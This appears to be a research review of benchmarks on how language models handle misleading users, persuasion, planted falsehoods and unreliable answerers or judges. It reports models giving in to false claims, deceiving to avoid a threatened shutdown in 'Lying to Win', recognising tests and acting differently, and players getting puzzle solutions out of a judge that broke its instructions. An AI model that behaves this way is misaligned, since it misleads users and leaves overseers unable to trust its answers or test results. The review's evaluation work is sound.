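|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and maintained this answer at turn 9, but agreed with the user at turn 12. The figures include a few questions the model never answered correctly, but excluding them barely changes the results. With 100 questions of each kind, the nine-point difference between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude on false facts could be due to chance.

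The adaptive user accounts for much of the effect. By turn 5, DeepSeek collapsed on 50% of the false-fact questions with the adaptive user, but on 20% with a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the simulated user and the judge. A human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors on that scale couldn't explain the rise between turns 5 and 25.

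Tang and colleagues found that emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, about twice the rate for plain disagreement. But emotional appeals were among the least effective tactics in DuET-PD. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues counted partial concessions, which an emotional message may produce without changing the answer. Their simulated user also chose when to use each tactic, and may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening its position.

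Rankings vary between tests too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in SPINE, but in *Jagged Judges* it kept 79% of its verdicts on average, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5. *Jagged Judges* tested contestable judgments rather than facts, and step-by-step reasoning was switched on for Gemini but not for the Claude and GPT models. Depending on the type of pressure, between 56% and 70% of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong. The arguments didn't necessarily favour error, because with two possible verdicts, random changes would produce a figure of 60% if 60% of the original verdicts were right.

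### Adversarial nudges about films and books

A user can also mislead a model without openly disagreeing. Dutta, Datta and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology (2025) developed a test of such "adversarial nudges" in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*. A model first writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel. It then judges which are true without seeing their labels. Finally, a user mentions the two false ones as favourite scenes.

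In a simpler experiment, the user chats about a film and then asks about "the scene with the Hitler reference", repeating the question more explicitly if necessary. The researchers estimate that about 12% of the 1,000 films contain such a reference.

| Model | Agreed with its own false statement about a film | Confirmed a Hitler reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Very few cases | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 11.2% | 39.3% |
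| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64.6% | 77.3% |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the differences in the first column. Gemini classified 94% of its own film statements correctly, slightly more than Claude, yet it later praised many of the invented scenes. But there is no independent answer key, so some of the supposed falsehoods may be true.

GPT-5 resisted most of its own false statements but confirmed a Hitler reference in two thirds of the films. It may be easier to reject a specific event that contradicts the plot than to rule out a passing reference. Claude confirmed a reference in 9.2% of the films, which is close to the true rate, but these may not be the films that contain one.

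### Does the changed answer last?

Separate checks in DuET-PD and in the study by Huang, Kwak and An count against politeness as a general explanation for why models agree with users who dispute a correct answer. A model that agreed only out of politeness should still give the right answer when asked separately, but the models gave the wrong answer in these checks too. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports a similar result for models that adopted false answers in group discussions. When the researchers asked for a model's own view, 86% of the false answers remained false and 9% became true.

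In all these checks, the persuasive messages were still part of the conversation. An ordinary chat doesn't alter the model itself, so an answer that a model adopted only under pressure should disappear in a new conversation, unless a memory feature carries the argument over.

Starting a new chat doesn't help when the error was the model's own. Tran took 81 questions that a Qwen model had answered wrongly twice. Asking again fixed two of the answers, starting a new chat fixed none, and supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

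Starting a new conversation also doesn't protect a model from the next attempt to persuade it. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) reports a small test of one model, DeepSeek-Chat, which gave the false answer for 48 of 50 facts within eight separate conversations.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* proposes a remedy that uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The researchers built two sets of pairs from the training half of their questions. "Resist" training rewards the model for answering correctly at first and for rejecting misleading arguments. "Holistic" training adds examples that reward accepting valid corrections. The researchers also tried simply instructing the model to consider the evidence carefully and accept only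 correct information.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages.

| Version | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Cautious instruction | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Resist training | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
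| Holistic training | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Resist training made the model keep nearly all of its correct safety answers, but also reject nearly all corrections. It would have ranked first on a test that measured only resistance.

Holistic training raised accuracy on safety questions from 4.21% to 76.54%, measured after misleading persuasion, and barely reduced willingness to accept corrections. Part of the gain came from better first answers, since accuracy before persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. Without that improvement, accuracy after persuasion would have been about 62%.

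The drawback was larger on knowledge questions, where the model accepted 89% of valid corrections instead of 99%. Misleading persuasion still made it abandon nearly three quarters of its correct answers, which left its accuracy at 9.9%. Safety questions may be easier to learn because the safe answer is always right, so a model can do well by favouring it whichever way the user argues. Knowledge questions have no such shortcut. The training and test questions used the same seven tactics, so the model might do worse against an adaptive user like the one in SPINE.

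Huang, Kwak and An trained their models only to resist pushback. Training raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 60.1% to 98.6%, though simply instructing it to maintain correct answers raised the score to 95.0%. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose only from 13.1% to 13.7% with training, but reached 39.2% with the instruction. The researchers didn't test valid corrections, so GPT-4o-mini may have scored well by becoming less likely to accept any correction, as Llama did after Resist training.

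## Which models keep their reasoning on track?

The experiments so far used different models on different tasks, so their scores are hard to compare. The table uses the retained share as a rough common scale for three tests. In BrainKing, by Chen and colleagues, the answerer gave two false answers per game. In the consultations of Luo and colleagues, patients fabricated symptoms. In the executable games of Fan and colleagues, a program gave one false answer and corrected it a turn later. All figures are percentages.

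| Misleading information | Model | Clean | Misled | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a similar entity | GPT-4 | 82.9 | 78.8 | 95 |
| | Falcon-180B | 55.0 | 51.0 | 93 |
| | Claude 2 | 85.4 | 68.3 | 80 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 32.2 | 17.4 | 54 |
| | BLOOM-7B | 43.3 | 12.3 | 28 |
| Fabricated symptoms | GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 77 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 71 |
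| | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 49.4 | 71 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 60.0 | 66 |
| Answer corrected later | DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 88 |
| | Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 36.0 | 82 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 57.6 | 78 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 75 |

The shares can only be compared within the same test. For example, GPT-4's 95% doesn't show that it is more robust than GPT-5.4, because BrainKing warned its players about wrong answers and stopped after two, while the patients could keep adding false symptoms for up to 20 turns.

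### Size

Chen and colleagues tested a small and a large version of four model families, and the large version always kept more of its accuracy. BLOOM kept 28% of its accuracy at 7 billion parameters and 86% at 176 billion, while Falcon kept 47% at 7 billion and 93% at 180 billion. The differences were smaller for Vicuna (54% at 7 billion, 83% at 33 billion) and LLaMA 2 (67% at 7 billion, 81% at 70 billion).

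Above a certain size, the advantage of larger models is much less clear. Vicuna-33B kept slightly more than LLaMA2-70B, which is about twice as large. In the persuasion tests by Huang, Kwak and An, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted better on average than the 72-billion-parameter version.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide among strong models

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy in both 2026 tests in the table, but it kept the smallest share of that accuracy among the five doctor models and ranked third of four in the games.

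When patients both invented symptoms and denied real ones, the differences between the doctor models almost disappeared. Accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 90.6% with cooperative patients, but only from 35.3% to 40.0% with these patients. Gemini dropped 54 points to 36.5%, so its skill at diagnosing cooperative patients gave it almost no advantage.

The ranking also depends on what the patient does. With patients who only denied real signs of illness, Gemini kept 92% of its accuracy, Qwen 90%, Claude 89%, GPT-5.4 87% and DeepSeek 75%. Gemini came first with denial and last with fabrication, on the same 85 cases. The difference is 20 correct diagnoses, too many to put down to chance. But DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen are within two points of one another under fabrication, which is too close to rank them.

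GPT-5.4 kept about three quarters of its accuracy in both 2026 tests. It ranked first in the test with fabricated symptoms and last in the test with corrected answers, because the other models kept more of their accuracy after a correction than after fabricated symptoms.

### Why the retained share favours weak models

A weak model can keep most of its score even if it ends up guessing. In one of Fan and colleagues' simplest games, the hidden number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Suppose a weak model drops from 30% to 25% in this kind of game. It now does no better than guessing, but it has kept 83% of its original score. A strong model that drops from 90% to 70% has kept only 78%.

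The bias can also arise without guessing. A weak model tends to solve only the easiest cases, where plenty of evidence points to the right answer and a single falsehood does little harm. A strong model also solves harder cases, where a falsehood is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. Comparing models only on the cases they all solve in the clean condition would be fairer, but none of the three studies reports this comparison.

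This bias affects the comparison on corrected answers, where DeepSeek kept 88% of its score and Gemini kept 78%. Gemini still solved 57.6% of the games after a false answer, more than DeepSeek solved without one. However, the bias can't explain why the small models collapsed in BrainKing, since it would have raised the share they kept.

### Questioning style

Luo and colleagues suggest that some models resist false information because of how they ask questions. A doctor who takes a systematic history asks about medication and past illnesses whatever the suspected diagnosis. An invented symptom can much more easily steer the questions of a doctor who pursues one hypothesis early and asks mainly about it, because changing the hypothesis changes the questions.

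The main example is a patient with a reaction to haloperidol. Claude asked about medication and diagnosed the patient correctly, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about it. GPT-5.4 normally asked far more questions than Claude, so a longer interview does not necessarily cover more topics. Claude drew out about 8% of a patient's facts per turn, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4.

The example doesn't seem to generalize. The patient in this case both fabricated and denied symptoms. Across all 85 cases with such patients, Claude and Gemini each got 36.5% right and GPT-5.4 got 40.0%. If Claude does take a more systematic history, that didn't give it an overall advantage.

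The number of questions a model asked fits the results somewhat better. DeepSeek asked many questions both as a doctor and in the games, Gemini asked few in both, and DeepSeek retained more than Gemini in both. GPT-5.4 asked many questions as a doctor, where it ranked first, but few in the games, where it ranked last and its wins took 7.9 turns on average. In the games, though, a model that asked few questions might have submitted its answer before the correction arrived.

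A published BrainKing game shows how further questions can help. The target was a guitar, but Claude 2 was told that players hold the instrument against the shoulder and that it is no larger than a violin, both of which suggested a violin. Claude 2 kept asking about other features. The answer to question 11 was that the instrument had a fretted neck, and Claude 2 went on to guess correctly.

None of these studies gave the same model two different questioning styles. The closest is the experiment on technical faults in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, where removing the search for evidence against the leading explanation lowered the score. This result supports looking beyond the first hypothesis, although most of the users in that test weren't misleading.

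### Does explicit reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which might help them defend a correct answer because they can recheck it when a user objects. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used 700 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions to test nine models they class as reasoning models.

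Whenever a model answered correctly, the user sent eight challenges in random order:

- asking "Are you sure?"
- disagreeing and telling the model to think again
- suggesting a particular wrong answer
- saying that they had trusted the model and now felt misled
- calling the response stupid
- claiming to be an expert
- saying that most people disagree
- pretending to agree with the model while naming a wrong answer

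The table gives the results as percentages, except in the last column. The third column shows the share of initially correct answers that the model retained.

| Model | Correct at first | Still correct, average over eight turns | Never changed to a wrong answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6 | 98.9 | 94.3 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7 | 98.5 | 95.2 | 15 |
| Grok-3 | 85.3 | 97.7 | 93.5 | 49 |
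| Grok-4.1 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 85.8 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 86.8 | 22 |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9 | 95.0 | 79.7 | 77 |
| GPT-4o (comparison) | 78.1 | 91.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9 | 89.9 | 59.6 | 286 |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 47.7 | 75 |

Claude 4.5 had the best first answers but was the least stable, changing more than half of them at some point. It later returned to many of them, often after at least two turns of wrong answers. Because it started with more correct answers, it still averaged 573 correct under pressure, compared with 572 for GPT-5.1. On correct answers alone, a user would have little reason to prefer either model, but Claude reversed itself much more often.

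Seven of the nine models kept more of their correct answers than GPT-4o did. Li and colleagues count eight, using a score that gives each answer more weight than all later answers combined. The eighth is DeepSeek-R1, whose advantage on that score is barely significant (p = 0.046), which is weak evidence after nine comparisons.

These results don't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. The slower models also didn't do better. The five fastest kept 96% to 99% of their correct answers, while the four slowest kept 86% to 96%. Response time is only a rough measure of reasoning, since it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

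Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative, but the results are mixed. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, reasoning made Qwen3 32B much better at challenging alarming measurements. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, it helped a Qwen model only slightly against misleading information, and in Feng and colleagues' case reports, it made DeepSeek V4 Flash diagnose far too early. Reasoning seems most useful when the conversation already contains the decisive evidence, and it can do harm when the model should wait for more.

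### Why the reasoning models changed their answers

Li and colleagues sort the failures into five types, four of which depend on the message before the change. The last column shows each total divided by the number of different messages in that group.

| Failure type | Preceding message | Failures | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?" or "Think again" | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Expert, majority or false agreement | 337 | 112 |
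| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt feelings or rudeness | 278 | 139 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Any | 239 | – |

The paper stresses that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures, and calls suggestion hijacking the rarest type. But only one message counts as a suggestion, and it did more harm than the average message from two of the other three groups. This agrees with the paper's finding that suggesting a wrong answer caused the highest or second-highest rate of changes in every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective message overall.

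Reasoning fatigue is meant to describe a model reasoning worse in later turns, but for all nine models, the number of these failures exactly equals the number of answers that switched between right and wrong at least three times. The totals also show that these answers are already counted under the other failure types. The category therefore shows that some answers kept switching, but not that fatigue or anything like it was the cause.

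Models had different weaknesses. Claude was especially sensitive to hearing that most people disagreed. In one example, it correctly named Mars as the Red Planet and then switched to Venus. Grok-4.1 changed 92 answers, 44 of them after the user suggested a wrong one. In one case, it first said that the largest organ in the human body is the skin, then justified the user's wrong answer, the liver, by reasoning that the user might mean internal organs.

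The order of the messages may have affected these comparisons. Grok-4.1 kept 98.3% of its correct answers in the fifth turn, 91.5% in the sixth, 92.6% in the seventh and 98.3% in the eighth. A separate random order for each question should have smoothed out such a sudden dip, so all of Grok's questions in that run probably shared one order, with a particularly effective message in the sixth turn. If so, a model's score depends partly on when that message arrived.

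### Do confidence scores help?

If a model is usually more confident when it is right, reminding it of its confidence might help it resist pressure. Li and colleagues tested this with Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), a method from earlier work that adds a confidence score to each previous answer in the conversation. To get the score, they have the model end its reply with "The correct answer:" and a letter, and then calculate:

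confidence = exp(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each piece of that closing phrase. The scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The scores averaged 93.5%, and Li and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models overconfident.

The formula could produce high scores without overconfidence. Four of the five pieces of the closing phrase are the same every time, so the model can predict them almost perfectly. If it gives each of them a probability of 1 and the letter 0.5, the confidence score is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. An average score of 93.5% would correspond to a probability of about 71% for the letter. This weakens the claim about overconfidence, but it doesn't help CARG, because the rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

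The researchers compared versions of CARG on GPT-5.1. The model kept 98.50% of its correct answers without CARG, 98.29% with scores based on the closing phrase, 98.39% with scores based on the whole response, and 98.88% with random scores. They suggest that random scores help by preventing the model from relying on unreliable ones. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the paper elsewhere reports 98.92% for GPT-5.1 without CARG. Two runs of the same condition therefore differed by about as much as random scores appeared to help.

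GPT-5.1 also had almost no room for improvement. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost many more correct answers, so they would have been a much better test of whether confidence scores can help.

### The models of late 2026

None of the experiments above includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they give no retained share for these models. Developers publish related results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but most of these results concern slightly earlier models and different weaknesses.

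Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, which is different from being misled. A commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that the model was also relatively willing to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify, which is closer to being misled. These findings also bear on Fable because, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

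According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better on nearly every measure of honesty than any other Claude model tested. The evaluation covered properties such as resistance to false premises and to pressure to give in.

A newer model can improve on its predecessor and still give in during a long argument. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less inclined than Sonnet 4.6 to tell users what they want to hear. Yet in SPINE, the test with a persistent and sincerely mistaken user, Sonnet 5 eventually endorsed 74% of the false facts. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

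Newer models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema says Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognizes a test of misleading information may be more suspicious of a planted falsehood than it would be of an ordinary user's mistake.

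## What do these tests measure, and how do they relate to wider robustness tests?

In many of the tests so far, a second language model plays the answerer. It may accidentally give a false answer because it gets a fact wrong or doesn't keep to one target. The questioner can't tell these errors from planted falsehoods, and they can lower its score even in the clean condition.

### Does the answerer have a fixed target?

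A person playing Twenty Questions remembers the secret, but a language model works out each reply from the text of the conversation, so it may not have a fixed secret if it never writes one down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* by giving models ten numbers or ten entities and telling them to choose one secretly. After each yes-or-no answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which target it had chosen, so the original conversation continued without that question.

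The table shows how often the named target changed from one turn to the next and how many dialogues contained answers that contradicted each other. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Target changed: numbers | Target changed: entities | Contradictions: numbers | Contradictions: entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 42.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 81.0 | 41.5 |
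| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12.3 | 0 | 2.9 |

Nearly every dialogue had at least one change. The exact rates are uncertain because the percentages are consistent with only about 20 to 40 dialogues per model, many of which shared their opening turns. The number game may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers asked for the target's position in the list and a model could confuse a number with its position.

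A change of target can mislead the questioner even if the answers never contradict each other. Suppose the answerer starts with a tiger and truthfully says that the animal lives wild in Asia. Its target then shifts to a leopard, which also lives in Asia, and it says that the animal often climbs trees. If the experimenter recorded "tiger" at the start, the questioner has received an unplanned false answer that is true of a similar animal.

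A model can change its secret word without contradicting itself, so Gemini 2.0 Pro's high success rate in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, where a model loses only by contradicting itself, doesn't show that it kept the same word throughout. Training a model on one measure may not improve the other. When Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its target in the number game, changes fell from 36.8% to 14.0% of turns, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction.

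Luo and colleagues report that the drift occurred unless the conversation included the model's chosen target. The simplest remedy is to put the target in the answerer's instructions, as BrainKing, MedDialBench and the Entity-Deduction Arena do.

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had the answerer write down its chosen object in every reply. It first answered questions that had the same answer for all the remaining objects, such as whether a fruit is edible. The researchers then made one copy of the conversation for each object and asked in each copy whether that object was the chosen one. An answerer with a fixed choice should say yes in exactly one copy.

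Under neutral rules, none of the three models denied all the objects. When told that a "yes" meant losing, each model denied them all in at most 1.3% of games. When threatened with shutdown if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.7% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42.0%, while GPT-4o never did.

Marioriyad and colleagues call these denials deception. However, the score counts only the yes or no, so a model that switched to a different object in each copy would score the same as one that lied about a fixed object. A model that said yes to two objects would also count as honest. The lesson for robustness tests is to avoid giving the answerer a strong reason to stop the questioner from winning.

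### How often does the answerer make mistakes?

Even when the target is fixed, a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Huang and colleagues checked for this in Twenty Questions, where the answerer could reply "yes", "no" or "pass", and in a clinical task, where the answerer matched the doctor's question to an item of patient information.

| Check | Twenty Questions | Clinical task |
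|---|---|---|
| Same answerer, same question repeated | 91.9–95.6% agreement | 94.0–97.7% agreement |
| Different answerer models | 93.4–94.1% agreement | 94.0% agreement |
| Comparison with human judgment | 90.7–96.0% agreement | 88% clearly correct |

In Twenty Questions, most disagreements were about whether to say "pass". For example, when asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, a Qwen model said yes, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 passed. Clear errors were much rarer. On 1,669 turns where two stronger models agreed on a definite yes or no, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. The questioner lost 72% of the 111 games, but only one game contained an identifiable error, so false answers can't explain most of the losses.

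This audit leaves out unclear questions, which can still affect the score. If two answerers agree on 93.4% of replies and their disagreements are independent, they would give identical replies to 20 questions only about a quarter of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-5's score depended so much on which model answered.

The clinical answerer made more serious mistakes. It matched the doctor's question to the wrong item in 7% of 200 manually checked replies. For instance, when a doctor asked about the type of hair loss, the answerer treated it as a question about duration. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, a ten-question consultation would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one.

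Huang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their logic, mathematics and gene-regulation problems by using programs that calculate each answer from the rules. This is the most reliable option, but it works only when the researchers can write down all the rules in advance.

### Players that get the solution from the judge

Even a reliable answerer can fail in ways that a questioner exploits. *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 176 situation puzzles, in which a player hears a strange story and asks questions to find the explanation. GPT-4o was given the solution, answered the questions and judged the final guess.

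Some players gave up and asked for the solution. The judge revealed it, against its instructions, and then congratulated them for repeating it. Other players announced a new puzzle, supplied the answer themselves and received credit for solving it. The last column shows the published totals without these cases.

| Model | Puzzles counted as solved | Solved without these shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 56 |
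| GPT-4o | 55 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 16 |

After the correction, DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from seven puzzles to one, and Llama 3.1 8B drops from slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini to far behind it.

The same judge did well in ordinary checks. It agreed with human annotators on 462 of 500 replies to questions, and 11 of the other 38 replies were also acceptable. On final guesses, it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (both kappas were about 0.69). So high average agreement doesn't rule out a few failures that decide who wins. Dong and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the conversations as well as scoring the final answers. Restricting the answerer to a few fixed words would also stop it from revealing the solution.

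They also noticed that DeepSeek sometimes guessed key parts of a solution without asking about them. They suspect the puzzles were in its training data but couldn't check. A model that already knows a puzzle would be hard to mislead about it, so a test of misleading answers should use new material where possible.

### What a sound test needs

These problems, together with those in the earlier experiments, suggest six requirements.

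| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A known truth | Nobody can say which answers were false |
| A checked answerer | Accidental errors add to the planted ones |
| A matched clean condition | A different hint or prompt may explain the loss |
| A fixed number and timing of false answers | One model may face more falsehoods than another, or have fewer questions left to deal with them |
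| A statement of whether the model was warned | Readers can't tell whether the model detected the problem by itself |
| Proof that the target can still be found | Even an ideal questioner might have lost |

The executable games of Fan and colleagues meet several of these requirements, because a program stores the ground truth and gives its one false reply at a fixed point. BrainKing warned its players and didn't report how many false answers each received.

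False answers given at the same turn can do different amounts of harm. If the second answer is always false, one model may have asked whether the target is alive and another whether it has stripes. A false answer about being alive would usually rule out far more candidates. Researchers could report how many candidates each false answer wrongly eliminated, which would show whether some models were simply unlucky.

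Huang and colleagues define a measure called final sufficiency, which records whether the answers leave only one possible target, regardless of what the model guesses. The measure assumes that all answers are true. If up to k answers may be false, researchers can adapt it to check whether the target can still be found. They keep every candidate that contradicts no more than k answers and check whether only the target remains.

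For example, suppose the candidates are a tiger, a leopard and a lion, and the answers are that the animal often climbs trees, has no spots and has stripes. The tiger contradicts one answer, while the leopard and lion each contradict two. If at most one answer is false, the target must be the tiger. A model that guesses leopard had enough information to identify the tiger but used it badly.

Another control is to have the model answer without asking any questions. On an existing medical test called MediQ, Huang and colleagues found that a Qwen model chose the right option in 58–69% of cases with only the initial information and 86–91% with the full information. False answers might do little harm to such a model because it needs few of the answers to its questions.

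### Where misleading information enters

Other robustness tests introduce the misleading information somewhere else. The examples in this table again involve a tiger.

| What the test alters | Example | Can a mistake affect what the model learns next? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one question | "Which big cat, sometimes compared with the leopard and the jaguar, has stripes?" | No |
| The sources found by search | A search about tigers returns a page about leopards | Yes, if the model chooses its own searches |
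| The premise of the question | "What is the annual interest rate on a tiger's stripes?" | No |
| The answers over several turns | The answerer says that the tiger often climbs trees | Yes |

Persuasion benchmarks also use several turns, but in most of them the model defends an answer rather than gathering evidence. Jailbreak tests try to make a model break its safety rules and measure whether it provides help it should refuse. The tests in the table measure whether a model correctly handles a legitimate or mistaken question.

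Tests that alter the answers are the most direct way to study multi-turn questioning. In Fan and colleagues' games, for example, a false reply lowered scores even when the program soon corrected it. The other three kinds of test isolate skills that a questioner also needs.

### Rewording the question

*ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite trivia questions in three ways, and annotators then corrected the results. The first replaces names with indirect descriptions, so "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a question about the person who let people converse across long distances. The second adds plausible wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla. The third buries the question in background information.

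The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples or instructions to reason step by step.

| Version | Average length in tokens | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.6 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 72.3 |
| Indirect descriptions | 41.9 | 46.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 62.3 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 32.0 |
| Extra background | 116.1 | 30.1 | 35.2 | 36.7 |

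Plausible wrong answers did more harm than extra background for all seven models in the study, even though the background versions were almost twice as long. This fits the evidence from conversations that a similar but wrong alternative is harder to handle than irrelevant text.

The size of the drop is less convincing because some rewritten questions no longer ask the same thing. For example, one original question asks for the capital of Australia. The version with distractors asks whether the capital has more people than one rival city or competes with another, but the expected answer is still "Canberra". A model could answer the new question sensibly and be marked wrong. The scoring also requires an exact match, so a correct name with a few extra words counts as wrong.

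The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can find the real question among distractions. In these tests, the model can't ask what the user means, and its mistakes don't change the evidence that comes later.

### Misleading search results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. More than half of the questions require the model to distinguish similar entities or events, so the difficulty often resembles the mix-ups in BrainKing. The hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions, chosen because several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, failed them on every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

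Search nearly tripled GPT-5's accuracy on Seal-0, from 15.3% to 43.2%, even though the questions were designed to produce bad search results. GPT-5 was tested after Seal-0 was published, so it may have been exposed to some of the material.

Search results can also make a model less accurate. On the larger Seal-Hard set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the researchers put Google results into its prompt. Even on questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have abandoned correct answers because of the search results, much as a model may abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it.

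Misleading pages don't explain all the errors. GPT-4.1 scored only 48.0% when it received just a page that supported the right answer, compared with 20.5% with ordinary search. People found the questions difficult too. On 50 of them, five researchers averaged 38.8% with free use of Google, and 50.4% after also receiving five pages, one of which contained the answer.

Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading search results, but their evidence is thin. OpenAI's o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 Seal-0 questions correctly at low, medium and high reasoning effort (11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%).

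SealQA is closer to multi-turn questioning than a reworded trivia question is, because some of the models choose their own searches. But the researchers don't control how many false statements each model reads, and the web changes. SealQA can show that a model copes poorly with conflicting sources, but not how much harm one false answer does.

### Questions with a nonsensical premise

BullshitBench v2 tests whether a model objects when the question itself makes no sense. According to Arena, a platform that compares AI models, the test has 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it.

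Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the premise in 91% of cases, Qwen 3.5 in 78%, GPT-5.4 in 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37%. The lowest rate across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 2%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made results worse for several model families.

These figures measure how a model responds as well as what it detects. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent reanalysis of 8,000 responses, gives the example of a Gemini 2.0 Flash response that all three judges scored zero. The response correctly pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, but then proposed a definition and a way to score it.

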